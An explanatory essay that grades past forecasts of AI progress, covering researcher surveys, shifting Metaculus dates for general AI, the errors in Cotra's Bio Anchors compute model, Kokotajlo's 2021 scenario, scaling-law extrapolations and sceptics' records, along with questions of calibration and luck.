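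Alexander was particularly impressed that the researchers had predicted AI would write high-school essays in 2023. That date also comes from the version that asked for a year, but the combined forecast was 2026.

The researchers also may not have thought hard about individual milestones. For 15 of the 32, the median answer in Levermore's table is exactly ten years. When Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different people, the typical forecast date had moved three years later, although six years had passed. Alexander suggests that researchers partly answer with a delay that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year. This habit would have produced good forecasts in 2016 but poor ones in 2022. The 2022 group expected AI to win at poker in 2027, though it had already beaten leading professionals in 2019. They also expected several tasks to take AI another four to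 ten years, but ChatGPT could do them three months later. By June 2023, AI had reached nine milestones before the group's median dates. None could have been late yet, because the earliest median date was 2024, but nine early ones in under a year is a poor result.

### How much these samples can show

The 2016 survey could not have revealed a modest bias. Levermore's estimates of the researchers' probabilities imply that about nine milestones would be reached, but even if those probabilities were correct and the milestones independent, the number could easily have been from five to fourteen. The tournament has more questions, but its 69 results average only about 17 per category, and a single cause, such as the price of graphics chips, could affect several of them. We also can't add the sets together to get a larger sample, because Metaculus included the tournament's questions in its review.

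Forecasters tended to underestimate benchmark scores in the years before mid-2023, as Prieto's tournament, Hypermind and the XPT all indicate. The wider sets of questions do not show that forecasters underestimated AI-related change in general, though people usually make that broader claim. Even for benchmarks, the tendency may not last. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was right or fairly close on four benchmarks and 20 points too low on a fifth, Cybench.

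## What became of the dates given in 2020 for human-level AI?

In 2020 several groups of forecasters expected human-level AI around the middle of the century. Most have since moved their dates earlier, some by more than twenty years. Nobody can grade the original dates yet, because they are still far off and no agreed version of the event has happened, though people often treat the revisions as proof that those dates were wrong. The forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, is easier to check because she calculated her date from trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, and we can compare the trends she assumed with the ones that followed.

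### Different dates for different things

Metaculus has two easily confused questions about general AI. One of them, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), asked users to date a "weakly general" system. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, this means a single system that can do a set of tasks a typical college graduate would find easy, such as solving the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The system must also be able to explain how it works. In early 2020 the users' combined forecast was 2050.

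The other question drops the word "weakly" and has much stricter requirements. The system must get through a two-hour conversation with people who are trying to expose it as a machine. It also needs expert knowledge in many fields and enough robotic skill to assemble things from written instructions. A system could meet the weaker definition years before the stronger one, and without being able to do most people's jobs.

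In August 2020, users of the web forum LessWrong posted their own probability distributions for when human-level AI would arrive. The organisers combined them, giving more weight to the forecasts that readers had voted for, and got a median of 20 June 2047. The forum set no common definition of human-level AI, and the contributors reasoned in very different ways. One assumed that AI research, which began in 1956, had an even chance of lasting another 64 years, as long as it had lasted already. Another gave a 25% chance that developers would reach human-level AI by enlarging and combining existing techniques, most likely around 2029, and spread most of the remaining probability evenly over the century. The combined median therefore matches few of the contributors' own expectations.

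AI researchers gave slightly later dates. The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked a new group in late 2019 about a lower target, which was for machines to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 289 respondents gave this an even chance by 2060. When Zhang and colleagues analysed the 2016 answers by the same method, they got 2058.

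Taken literally, the 2019 target was easier than the 2016 one, and AI had made three more years of progress, so researchers should have given it an earlier date. Either they had become more pessimistic or they paid little attention to the definition. Some of their other answers suggest they weren't more pessimistic. For example, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, while the 2016 group had said 2059. But the 49 people who answered the same question in both surveys moved their date for human-level AI from 2062 to 2076, although with so few people the change could easily be chance. As in 2016, the wording of the question also affected the answers. Researchers asked to name a year predicted waits about 57% shorter than those asked to give a probability.

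Cotra's 2020 report gave a median estimate of about 2052 for the arrival of transformative AI. Open Philanthropy uses that term for AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Four methods had thus produced dates between 2047 and 2060, and Scott Alexander at first counted their agreement in Cotra's favour. In the extracts collected as *Bio Anchors*, he then considers an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who cited Charles Platt's observation that people always predict human-level AI about thirty years ahead. Vernor Vinge, for example, said in 1993 that it would come by 2023, and Cotra's date was 32 years ahead. If forecasters start from a wait that sounds reasonable, as Alexander suspected the surveyed researchers did, their agreement adds little evidence. Alexander was unsure how far to accept this objection. Matthew Barnett tested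 Platt's rule on past predictions and found a median wait of 25 years, but only after excluding every date later than 2100, a cutoff that Alexander describes as arbitrary.

### How the dates moved

The dates on Metaculus moved much further than the others, and in both directions:

| When users made the forecast | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| August to November 2020 | 2032 | – |
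| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| Spring 2022 | 2036 | – |
| 2023, after GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 |

The forecast date for weakly general AI moved both earlier and later, which the three dates reported by The Decoder (2050, 2042 and 2026) do not show. It had already dropped to 2032 by August 2020, soon after GPT-3 appeared, and was still 2032 in November. By October 2021 it had risen by fifteen years, and someone comparing those two months would have concluded that forecasters had been expecting AI too soon. Users of the forecasting site were not sure why the date had risen, though one suggested that people had expected a GPT-4 that did not come.

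This movement came only partly from people changing their minds. About 20 users had answered the question when it was new, 747 had by the time of The Decoder's report, and about 1,700 had by October 2025. In spring 2022, when the date moved six years earlier, the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in one month. Newcomers who already expected AI soon could have moved the date even if no earlier forecaster had changed their answer.

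The forecast dates for the two questions do not always move together. The date for the weaker target, Anthony's question, moved ten months later, from 17 October 2027 on the question's page in October 2025 to 23 August 2028 in Metaculus's list of questions on general AI in July 2026. Over the same period, the date for the stronger target moved eight months earlier, so a headline about "the Metaculus date for AGI" could have reported either a delay or an acceleration, depending on which question it used.

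Grace's 2022 survey of researchers put human-level AI at about 2060, much the same as in 2016 and 2019, but the 2023 survey put it at 2047. The 2023 respondents still gave 2116 as the date by which machines could fully automate every occupation, although that sounds like nearly the same achievement. Cotra had moved her own median earlier, to about 2040, in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. She attributed the change mainly to further thought and conversation rather than to events.

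### What a changed date can show

The Metaculus date's move from 2050 to January 2026 does not show that the earlier forecasters were wrong by 24 years, because the new date was also a forecast. It is the only date in the table that has passed, and it was too early, since the question was still open in July 2026. This is weak evidence against the people who made the forecast, because a median date should be too early half the time, but it shows the risk of judging an old forecast by a newer one.

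A series of revisions can still reveal a mistake. Suppose Nora gives a 20% chance to human-level AI by 2040. She also thinks that in a year's time she is equally likely to say 20% or 40%. Then by her own reckoning the chance is 30%, halfway between them, and she should say 30% today. In general, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to give later:

p(now) = E[p(later)].

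If Nora can predict that she will raise her figure on average, she has left out something she already knows. Forecasters are probably making the same mistake if they keep revising in the same direction and an observer could have guessed their next revision.

The rule applies to the average change in a probability and does not carry over simply to median dates. Suppose Walter gives human-level AI a 2.3% chance of arriving in each year, whatever has happened so far. His median is always thirty years away, so every January he can be almost certain that his date will be one year later by the next January. He may still be perfectly calibrated, because the small chance that AI arrives within the year makes up for the likely delay. So Platt's rule does not by itself prove that forecasters are careless. The recent movement in the date for weakly general AI looks much like Walter's. The wait was 24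 months in October 2025 and 25 months in July 2026, as we would expect if users had learned little in between except that nobody had yet met the criteria.

A move to an earlier date is more informative. The passage of time alone can only push Walter's date later, so an earlier one requires either news or new forecasters. Calibration also limits how often a forecaster should raise a probability by a given amount. Suppose Nora gives an event a 10% chance and later raises this to 50%. If she is calibrated, the event happens in half of the cases where she reaches 50%. She can therefore reach 50% in at most a fifth of all cases, since otherwise the event would happen more than 10% of the time. If Metaculus users in early 2020 gave weakly general AI a 10% chance of arriving by January 2026, a calibrated group would have reached the 50% they gave it in 2023 at most one time in five.

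One chance in five is reasonable but not strong evidence that the 2020 dates were wrong. The evidence would be stronger if several groups had been surprised independently, but Metaculus users and AI researchers were reacting to the same few systems, mainly ChatGPT and GPT-4. Cotra's revision came earlier and is somewhat separate evidence. The later record does not strengthen the case, because the Metaculus dates have moved in both directions since 2023.

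### The sum behind Cotra's date

Cotra's model, usually called Bio Anchors, offers a better test because she wrote down how she reached her answer. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains the method and reviews how it did. Cotra estimated how much computation a developer would need to train a transformative system and how fast developers' access to computation was growing, then worked out when the available amount would reach the required amount.

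Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. To guess how many a transformative system would need, Cotra took a weighted average of five reference points, called anchors, mostly from biology. One natural anchor is the human brain, because a machine as capable as a person might need about as much computation as a person does. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes an estimate by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal may be equivalent to about one operation. The largest anchor was all the computation that animals' nervous systems did during evolution, most of it by microscopic worms.

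Two things increase what a developer can do. Developers can use more computation, by spending more money, buying cheaper chips, or running the chips for longer on one model. They can also find better algorithms, which get the same result from less computation. Multiplying the two gives effective compute. If it grows by a factor g each year, and the required amount is R times what developers have today, then the wait in years is

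T = log R / log g.

A simplified version of Cotra's calculation shows that the growth rate of effective compute can move the date by more than a decade, even if forecasters agree on how much is needed. Suppose human-level AI requires ten billion times as much compute as GPT-3 used. If effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, reaching that amount takes 25 years. If it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, it takes just under ten.

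### Which inputs were wrong?

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model that accounted for AI speeding up AI research, and this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with figures that Epoch AI had measured between 2020 and 2025. Most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra's model, and Alexander used them to evaluate it.

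Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and the price of computation closely. Their spending forecasts were impressive because the current boom in data centres had barely begun in 2020. Neither allowed for developers training each model for longer. Together, higher spending, cheaper chips and longer training increased the computation used to train the largest models by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

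The biggest error that Alexander found was in algorithms. Cotra assumed they would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and Epoch AI's figure is 3 times. Over five years, Cotra's rate compounds to an improvement of 1.3^5, or 3.7 times, and Epoch AI's to 3^5, or 243 times, which is about 65 times as large. If Epoch AI's figure is right, a developer in 2025 could do with one computer what Cotra's assumption would have required 65 to do. At the measured growth in effective compute of 10.7 times a year, developers gain a factor of 65 in about 21 months.

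Crox's figures for Davidson's model suggest a more even division between algorithms and computation than Alexander's account, which makes the error on algorithms sound like almost the whole explanation. Davidson had effective compute growing about 2.5 times a year, and Crox replaced this with about 12. Correcting the algorithms alone, from 1.3 to 3, would have raised 2.5 only to about 5.8. The remaining factor of two a year must have come from the computation itself, through longer training runs and smaller errors on spending and price. Over five years that compounds to a factor of between 30 and 40, not far short of the error on algorithms. Cotra's assumptions were not identical, so applying this to Cotra's model requires care, but it is a reason to doubt that the model was accurate apart from one bad input.

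Crox found that correcting the growth rates moved Davidson's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The measured rates were so far above the assumed ones that a simple calculation would have given a much earlier date, but Crox was cautious about how long they could last. Developers cannot multiply their spending by 2.5 every year for long. He expected that by about 2030 the next generation of models would require each leading company to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

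### Why Cotra set the rate low

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra acknowledged that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of her model.

Cotra's chief source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. In 2012 a program called AlexNet had set a new standard at labelling photographs. Hernandez and Brown rebuilt later programs and trained each until it matched AlexNet's accuracy. The best one from 2019 needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. The computation required had therefore halved roughly every 16 months, which means algorithms had become about 1.7 times as efficient each year. The trend was based on six programs. Cotra also knew of a 2013 study by Grace that covered six fields, most of them outside machine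 learning. A colleague who knew the results told her they implied a halving time of 13 to 36 months.

She then deliberately chose a slower rate, with a halving time of two to three years. Both studies covered narrow problems with clear tests, where large groups of researchers could work directly on improving the scores. Researchers could not work directly on the cost of training a transformative system, because nobody had ever trained one, so that cost would have to fall as a by-product of progress on other problems. The total might also not fall until separate advances in language, vision and movement had all arrived. She said there was a lot of room for judgement, and that some readers would prefer to adjust the other way.

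This caution explains only part of the error, most of which was already in the best evidence Cotra had. If she had used Hernandez and Brown's rate unchanged, she would have forecast a five-year improvement of about 13 times instead of 3.7, which is still short of 243 by a factor of 18.

Some critics suspect that Cotra, perhaps without noticing, adjusted her inputs until the date looked respectable, because a report that put transformative AI in the 2020s would have seemed absurd to many people in 2020. They point out that when she shortened her forecast in 2022, she changed about five things, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so she had other ways to reach an earlier date in 2020. Alexander took the suspicion less seriously after he looked into the details, because she had so few studies to choose from. The suspicion is hard to test, but she published her reasoning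 in enough detail for others to find the error, which few people who named a date in 2020 had done.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Alexander thinks Hernandez and Brown's figure was low because AlexNet's performance was an easy target. By 2019 researchers had long since found the obvious ways to reach it with less compute. He writes that later research found measured progress can vary tenfold depending on the difficulty of the task, and is faster at the limit of what AI can do.

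The history of chess programming could support a claim that algorithms improved slowly or a claim that they accounted for nearly all the progress, depending on the level of play chosen as the target. In a comparison reproduced in *Bio Anchors*, the researcher Paul Christiano estimated that modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less computation than the winner, Fritz, used. Spread over twenty years, this is an improvement of only about 1.2 times a year. But no practical amount of extra computation would make the old algorithms play as well as the best programs of 2015.

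The measured figure of 3 times a year has the same problem. In an online discussion that included Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, participants considered it too low for "catch-up" progress, which is roughly how much more cheaply developers can match the performance of an earlier model. One suggestion was equivalent to between 10 and 30 times. Such estimates can also depend on very little data. One participant withdrew a claim after rechecking how the results changed without particular models, and noticed that a single small model had been important to one of the trends.

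These differences compound. If the true rate were a factor of 2 a year, Cotra's five-year shortfall would be a factor of about 9 instead of 65. If it were a factor of 10 a year, the shortfall would be about 27,000. Cotra's rate was almost certainly too low, but we know only very roughly by how much.

Critics also raised a more basic doubt about whether better algorithms act like a multiplier at all. The model treats doubling an algorithm's efficiency as equivalent to doubling the number of chips. Yudkowsky objected that on this assumption, someone in 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the Go program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much computation. He thought this absurd, because researchers had not yet invented most of the methods AlphaGo relied on. Another critic asked how large ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, would have to be to compete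 with GPT-3.

Mark Xu, replying to the second critic, suggested that more computation improves each algorithm only within a certain range, beyond which the benefit soon fades. In his view, new algorithms matter mainly because they let developers make good use of larger computers. If he is right, effective compute is a sensible measure over a few years, while developers keep replacing their methods as their computers grow, but it means much less over several decades, such as the three for which Cotra needed it.

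### How much computation is enough?

Even a perfect forecast of growth would not have given Cotra a reliable date, because she also needed to know how much computation a transformative system would take, which nobody can yet check. The brain estimate alone ranges from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, a factor of ten thousand. At the growth rate in Davidson's model, 2.5 times a year, crossing that range would take ten years. At 10.7 times a year it would take four. A mistake about the required computation therefore shifts the date by fewer years when growth is faster, but only for as long as that growth lasts.

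Besides the brain's computing speed, Cotra had to estimate how efficient AI algorithms were compared with the brain. She judged those of 2020 to be about 300 times less efficient, give or take a factor of ten. Her reference points included other attempts to copy nature, such as dialysis machines, which are much less efficient than kidneys, and solar panels, which are more efficient than leaves. In a comment shared in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020, so someone using them in 2000 or 2040 would have reached almost the same figure. Yet algorithms become about 190 times more efficient in twenty years if they improve by Cotra's assumed factor of 1.3 a year, and more than three billion times more efficient if the factor is 3. An estimate that barely changes over such a period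 could be right for one year at most, and the comparisons gave no reason to think that year was 2020. Alexander had not seen this objection before, and asked whether everyone who discussed the report had missed it.

Crox's update of Davidson's model shows how strongly the forecast date depends on the assumed compute requirement. Davidson had assumed that full automation of the economy would take 10^36 operations with 2022 algorithms. Crox instead estimated the requirement from what existing systems could do. He guessed that the best AI of 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and combined this with Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. This lowered the requirement by a factor of five thousand, to 2 × 10^32. That change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, two years further than correcting the growth rates had.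 With both changes, the model gave late 2028.

The 2.5% was largely a judgement, and Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. So the more influential of his two corrections was also the less certain. It has an advantage over kidneys and solar panels, because later evidence can improve it. As AI systems take over more research tasks, forecasters can measure the share they do and revise the requirement, although they will still have to guess at the step from some of the tasks to all of them until it happens.

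Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, warned on his blog, Cold Takes, that Cotra's model assumes transformative AI will probably follow once someone can pay for the computation. A developer must also hire researchers, run experiments, and find a way for the system to practise the task an enormous number of times. An AI can play millions of games of chess against itself in a day, but it cannot run millions of year-long laboratory projects. If such practice is hard to arrange, transformative AI could arrive long after developers have the computation that Cotra thought they would need.

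## Which individual forecasters did well, and was it skill?

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has the strongest reputation of the individual forecasters from this period. In August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT, he published a year-by-year story of how AI might develop up to 2026, and much of what he wrote about the technology came true. Other people who made public forecasts, both enthusiasts and sceptics, have more mixed records. It is harder to tell whether any of them were skilled, because people usually single out a forecaster after seeing the results, and someone who always expects fast change will look good whenever change is fast.

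### Kokotajlo's story

Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, took it as given, then did the same for each later year. He attached no probabilities and expected events to diverge quickly from the story. Collier (2026) discussed the forecast with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, for the magazine Asterisk. He told her he had started from existing technology and asked what the obvious next step was. For example, developers could train a program that predicts text to hold a conversation, then have the chatbot write notes to itself before answering, and then have several such programs divide up a task and check each other's work. He called these arrangements "bureaucracies", and they resemble what developers now call agents.

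These are some of his main claims:

| What Kokotajlo described | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| People pay for chatbots that are fun but erratic | 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| Revenue can repay training costs within about a year | 2023 | OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $2 billion a year |
| The largest training run takes about 5 × 10^25 operations | 2024 | Grok-2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 3 × 10^25 |
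| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | US controls began in late 2022 |
| New factories start to ease the chip shortage | 2024 | The shortage got worse |
| AI propaganda spreads through politics | 2024 onwards | Much less than he had feared |
| AI matches experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | 2025 | A program called Cicero played well in 2022, against people who did not know what it was |
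| AI assistants do serious economic work | 2026 | Assistants arrived about when he expected |
| The internet splits into rival ideological territories | 2026 | It did not |

Even Kokotajlo expected some developments later than they happened. The chip controls came about two years earlier than in his story, and the Diplomacy program came about three years earlier. In his story, the notes that models write to themselves were still turning into gibberish in 2024, but Minerva had used written reasoning to set the MATH record in June 2022.

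He also underestimated algorithmic progress. He assumed somewhat faster trends than Cotra's, with better methods cutting the computation needed to train a given model to a tenth of its 2020 level by 2025. At the rate Epoch AI measured, they would have cut it to about 1/243 of that level. The story could hold up despite this mistake because few of its events depended on the exact rate.

### How accurate was the story?

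In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on *Astral Codex Ten*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", and then listed exceptions, including the export controls and Diplomacy. Alexander was hardly a neutral judge, because the post announced a new scenario that he had helped Kokotajlo write.

Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is a more systematic review. He picked out 35 claims about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong. (The totals in his table differ slightly because of an addition error.) The share he judged right fell from seven of nine claims for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024.

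Spicer graded the 35 claims in about an hour, mostly by intuition. One claim was only that in 2022 "the hype is building". He rated the claim that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024 among the most impressive, but Collier counts it as a miss because some developers did. Spicer also praised the forecast of the largest training run, but the model he cited had used about a fourteenth as much computation as predicted. A reader then pointed him to Grok-2, which is a much closer match.

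The list of claims depends on the grader too. When Spicer asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to extract predictions from the same text, it found two he had missed, which he accepted. It also graded the claims for 2022 and 2023, and its scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model could not search the web, so the gap exaggerates how far two careful people would disagree, but 19 out of 35 is still only an approximate score.

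Spicer thought the specific technical claims were more accurate than those about society. Nardo (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Forecasting alpha is running out*. Nardo argues that forecasters did well on AI's abilities because they took logarithmic graphs seriously, even when the graphs implied outcomes that sounded like science fiction, and that there are no comparable graphs for politics and culture.

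The story's political predictions were poor. Kokotajlo described chatbots and news feeds nudging people towards approved opinions, and Americans, Russians and Chinese living in separate online territories. He also mentioned in passing Kamala Harris's election in 2024. Here too he had extended a trend. He told Collier that technology companies in 2021 had seemed to favour the left when they moderated content, and that he had expected this to continue and AI to make it more effective. Instead, some of the companies became more neutral and others supported Donald Trump.

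Kokotajlo now thinks he was probably wrong about propaganda. He is not certain, because the people who run networks of fake accounts do not publish their results, so the effect could be negligible, or as large as he feared but hard to see.

The division between technical and political claims is less clean than Nardo suggests. Kokotajlo got the timing wrong on two technical subjects, the game Diplomacy and chip factories. He also expected developers to build capable agents by training language models on games, but they mostly used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. Among his political claims, he correctly foresaw a conflict over chips, though he dated it too late. He was best at predicting what developers would soon be able to do with software, and less reliable about how long factories would take to build or what governments and companies would choose to do.

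### Forecasting from the scaling laws

Kokotajlo wrote a story around his trends, but two writers in 2020 tried to calculate directly from the scaling laws. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen used a formula for the loss of a GPT-3-like model:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048).

C is the computation used in training, in petaflop/s-days of about 8.6 × 10^19 operations each. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much computation gives a loss of 1.24, which is 28% lower.

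Branwen compared this with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which he thought had halved the loss. He seems to have mixed units, calculating GPT-2's loss with a base-2 logarithm while the formula uses natural logarithms. In the formula's units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 had reduced it by only about a quarter. The correction helps his case, because it means the next thousandfold increase would reduce the loss by about as much as the step to GPT-3 had.

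He did not know what a model with a loss of 1.24 would be able to do, and wrote that he knew of nobody who did.

He did predict that larger models would keep improving and that developers could usefully build them with trillions of parameters. But he thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race, and he wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind lacked the necessary vision. Within two years both were making scale a priority, as he acknowledged in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. He was right that scaling would work, but he underestimated how quickly others would be persuaded.

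His essay also shows how a forecast can later look better than it was. In 2020 he asked whether GPT-3 would start an arms race in which people would soon discuss far larger and more general systems. In October 2025 he added the note "Roughly, yes". A reader who sees only that passage could credit him with predicting the race, although elsewhere on the same page he calls it unlikely.

In May 2022 Branwen made a set of forecasts for the following two years. He expected the methods that had worked for text and images to succeed with video, and he expected someone to apply them to music. A month before Minerva was released, he also suggested that progress in mathematics might suddenly speed up. This was a better guess than the Hypermind contestants', though he only said "perhaps". He also predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to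 their models, but they rushed to do so after ChatGPT. He now calls this his most important wrong prediction.

He had also forecast that there would be at least one shift nobody expected, and he thinks ChatGPT was probably it. ChatGPT therefore counts as both a failure and a success in his record. However, a forecast that something surprising will happen is very hard to get wrong.

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden tried to answer the question that Branwen had left open. He plotted the benchmark scores of eight models of different sizes, the largest being GPT-3, against each model's loss. He then used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to estimate how much computation it would take to reach a lower loss, and therefore a higher score.

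He extended the scores by fitting both straight lines and S-shaped curves. A score cannot rise above its maximum, so it must eventually level off, but his data stopped too early to show where. He preferred the S-curves as a median forecast but suspected they would be too low. *Predictions for GPT-N* describes a similar exercise on the same results and warns that extending a trend over many more orders of magnitude is dangerous when the models span only three.

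Finnveden concluded that a model would need at least a thousand times GPT-3's computation to come close to the best possible scores, which would have cost about $1 billion in 2020. He thought a model would more likely than not succeed with 100,000 to a million times as much computation as GPT-3, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better algorithms and cheaper chips might reduce that cost to $1 billion to $10 billion within ten years. He thought such a model could quite easily be adapted to customer service or the work of a personal assistant, but probably could not automate most of the economy.

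He also found that two of the formulas he was using, both from Kaplan and colleagues, conflicted for very large models. The first predicted the lowest loss that a developer could reach with a given amount of computation. The second predicted the loss from the size of the model and the amount of text. Training a model with N parameters on D pieces of text takes about 6ND operations, so the second formula also implied how much computation was needed to reach a given loss. Beyond about a trillion parameters, that was more than the first formula required. Finnveden used the second formula.

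Then in 2022 DeepMind's work on Chinchilla produced new scaling laws, which favored smaller models trained on more text. Finnveden added Google's PaLM to his graph that April in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022). A commenter on that post estimated by eye that 10^25 operations could now achieve what would have taken 10^27 under the old laws. If so, the computation needed for training at that scale had fallen a hundredfold in little more than a year. Finnveden had said that a ten- or hundredfold gain in efficiency within five years would not surprise him, so the gain was within his range but came early.

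Like Cotra, he relied on trends that understated how fast algorithms would improve. He forecast computation and cost but gave no dates for the scores, so his main estimates can't be graded year by year. Grok-2 used only about a hundred times as much computation as GPT-3, but it also used better methods, so even a very high score from such a model would not show what GPT-3's methods could have achieved with the same computation.

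### The sceptics

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year for 32 years. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), he reported that five had been entirely accurate. Apart from one prediction he admitted was hot-headed, he found none that had proved too pessimistic, and he worried that he had been too optimistic overall.

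He had good reason to be pleased with his forecasts about self-driving cars. He had collected 21 predictions that other people had made by March 2017, and by the start of 2021 twelve of them had failed to come true on time. Tesla had no robo-taxis at the end of 2020, though Elon Musk had promised a million by then.

But Brooks's scoring favours cautious predictions. Many of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so they fail only if it happens sooner. For example, he predicted that public motorways would have a lane reserved for driverless cars no earlier than 2021. When 2020 ended without one, he counted the prediction as correct, though he admitted that he had expected such lanes to come and that nobody seemed to be working on them. A prediction of "no earlier than 2100" would have earned the same mark. When progress is slow, such predictions succeed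 even if the forecaster is wrong about what will happen. Brooks also gave latest dates for some events, and those are more informative.

His view of AI in 2020 has held up poorly. He wrote that the field had reached no big milestones that year, called GPT-3 an overhyped stupidity, and doubted that anyone would look back fondly on the year's advances thirty years later. Nobody can grade that last claim until 2050, but GPT-3 led to ChatGPT, and it is now difficult to argue that 2020 was an unimportant year. His general suspicion of publicity helped him make good forecasts about cars, but it led him to underestimate language models.

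In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nostalgebraist expected larger models to improve at abstract reasoning but remain weak at it compared with their other abilities, and he thought that "little will come of it". AI systems' gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 is strong evidence against this. The systems can solve very hard problems, even if, as he could still argue, they only produce text that looks like reasoning.

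Gary Marcus is harder to grade. In 2020 he and Ernest Davis published examples of GPT-3's mistakes, such as a story in which grape juice is fatal. These accurately showed what the system did at the time, and later progress does not make them wrong. They suggest that its understanding was shallow, but they are not forecasts of whether a system ten times larger would make the same mistakes in 2023. Critics sometimes count every example that a newer model handles correctly as a failed prediction by Marcus, and supporters count every new mistake as a success. Neither is fair unless he said in advance which mistakes would remain, and until when.

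### A record with misses in it

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has made predictions for the year ahead since 2018. Its editors have graded 69 of them, and the report's *The Calls We Got Right* lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

Three of the successes featured there appear to come from the 2020 edition. These were the predictions that transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, would spread from language to computer vision, that the chip company NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of Arm, and that a leading AI drug-discovery company would go public or sell for over $1 billion. Because they were selected for being successful, they cannot show how accurate the 2020 predictions were as a group.

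The overall rate is also hard to interpret because the editors gave no probabilities. A 48% success rate would be excellent calibration if they thought each prediction had an even chance, but terrible if they were nearly sure of each one. They also graded some predictions generously. They had predicted that investors would put over $100 million into organisations dedicated to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They featured this as a success because Anthropic raised $450 million, although Anthropic also builds and sells AI models. Still, because the editors reported their 23 misses, their record is more informative than that of a forecaster famous for a single success.

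### Was it skill?

The simplest reason to doubt that a successful forecast shows skill is selection. Suppose a hundred people each publish a story about the next five years, and each has a 5% chance of being impressively right by luck. On average, five will succeed, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If readers look only at the successful stories, the forecasters will seem to have had foresight.

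Few people had written anything as detailed as Kokotajlo had, and he invited critics to produce a more accurate story of their own from 2021. That is a fair reply to someone who mocks his mistakes with hindsight, but with so few comparable forecasts, we do not know how well another informed person would have done. Readers could also have celebrated any essay, graph or bet that happened to come true, not just a long story.

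His 19 successes are also not independent evidence, because he wrote each year assuming that the previous ones had happened as described. Once he had guessed that chatbots would be popular, it was natural to predict excitement, revenue and new companies too. He told Collier that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

Spicer tried to allow for this by also scoring how hard each prediction was, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something with no trend to go on. He multiplied this by a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for correctness. This rewards gambling. A safe prediction with a difficulty of 1 earns 2 points, while one with a difficulty of 5 and only a 25% chance of being right earns 10 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of 2.5. So a forecaster could raise his average by replacing sensible claims with reckless ones. A proper scoring rule would prevent this,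 but it requires forecasters to give probabilities.

Another possibility is that the successful forecaster simply leans towards fast change. Suppose Nora gives an 80% chance to each of ten developments, whatever they are. Walter tries to tell them apart, giving some 80% and others 20%, and is on the wrong side once in every ten. In a fast period eight of the ten happen, and in a slow one only two do. These are their Brier scores, where lower is better:

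| | Fast period | Slow period |
|---|---|---|
| Nora, who always says 80% | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Walter, who tells them apart | 0.10 | 0.10 |

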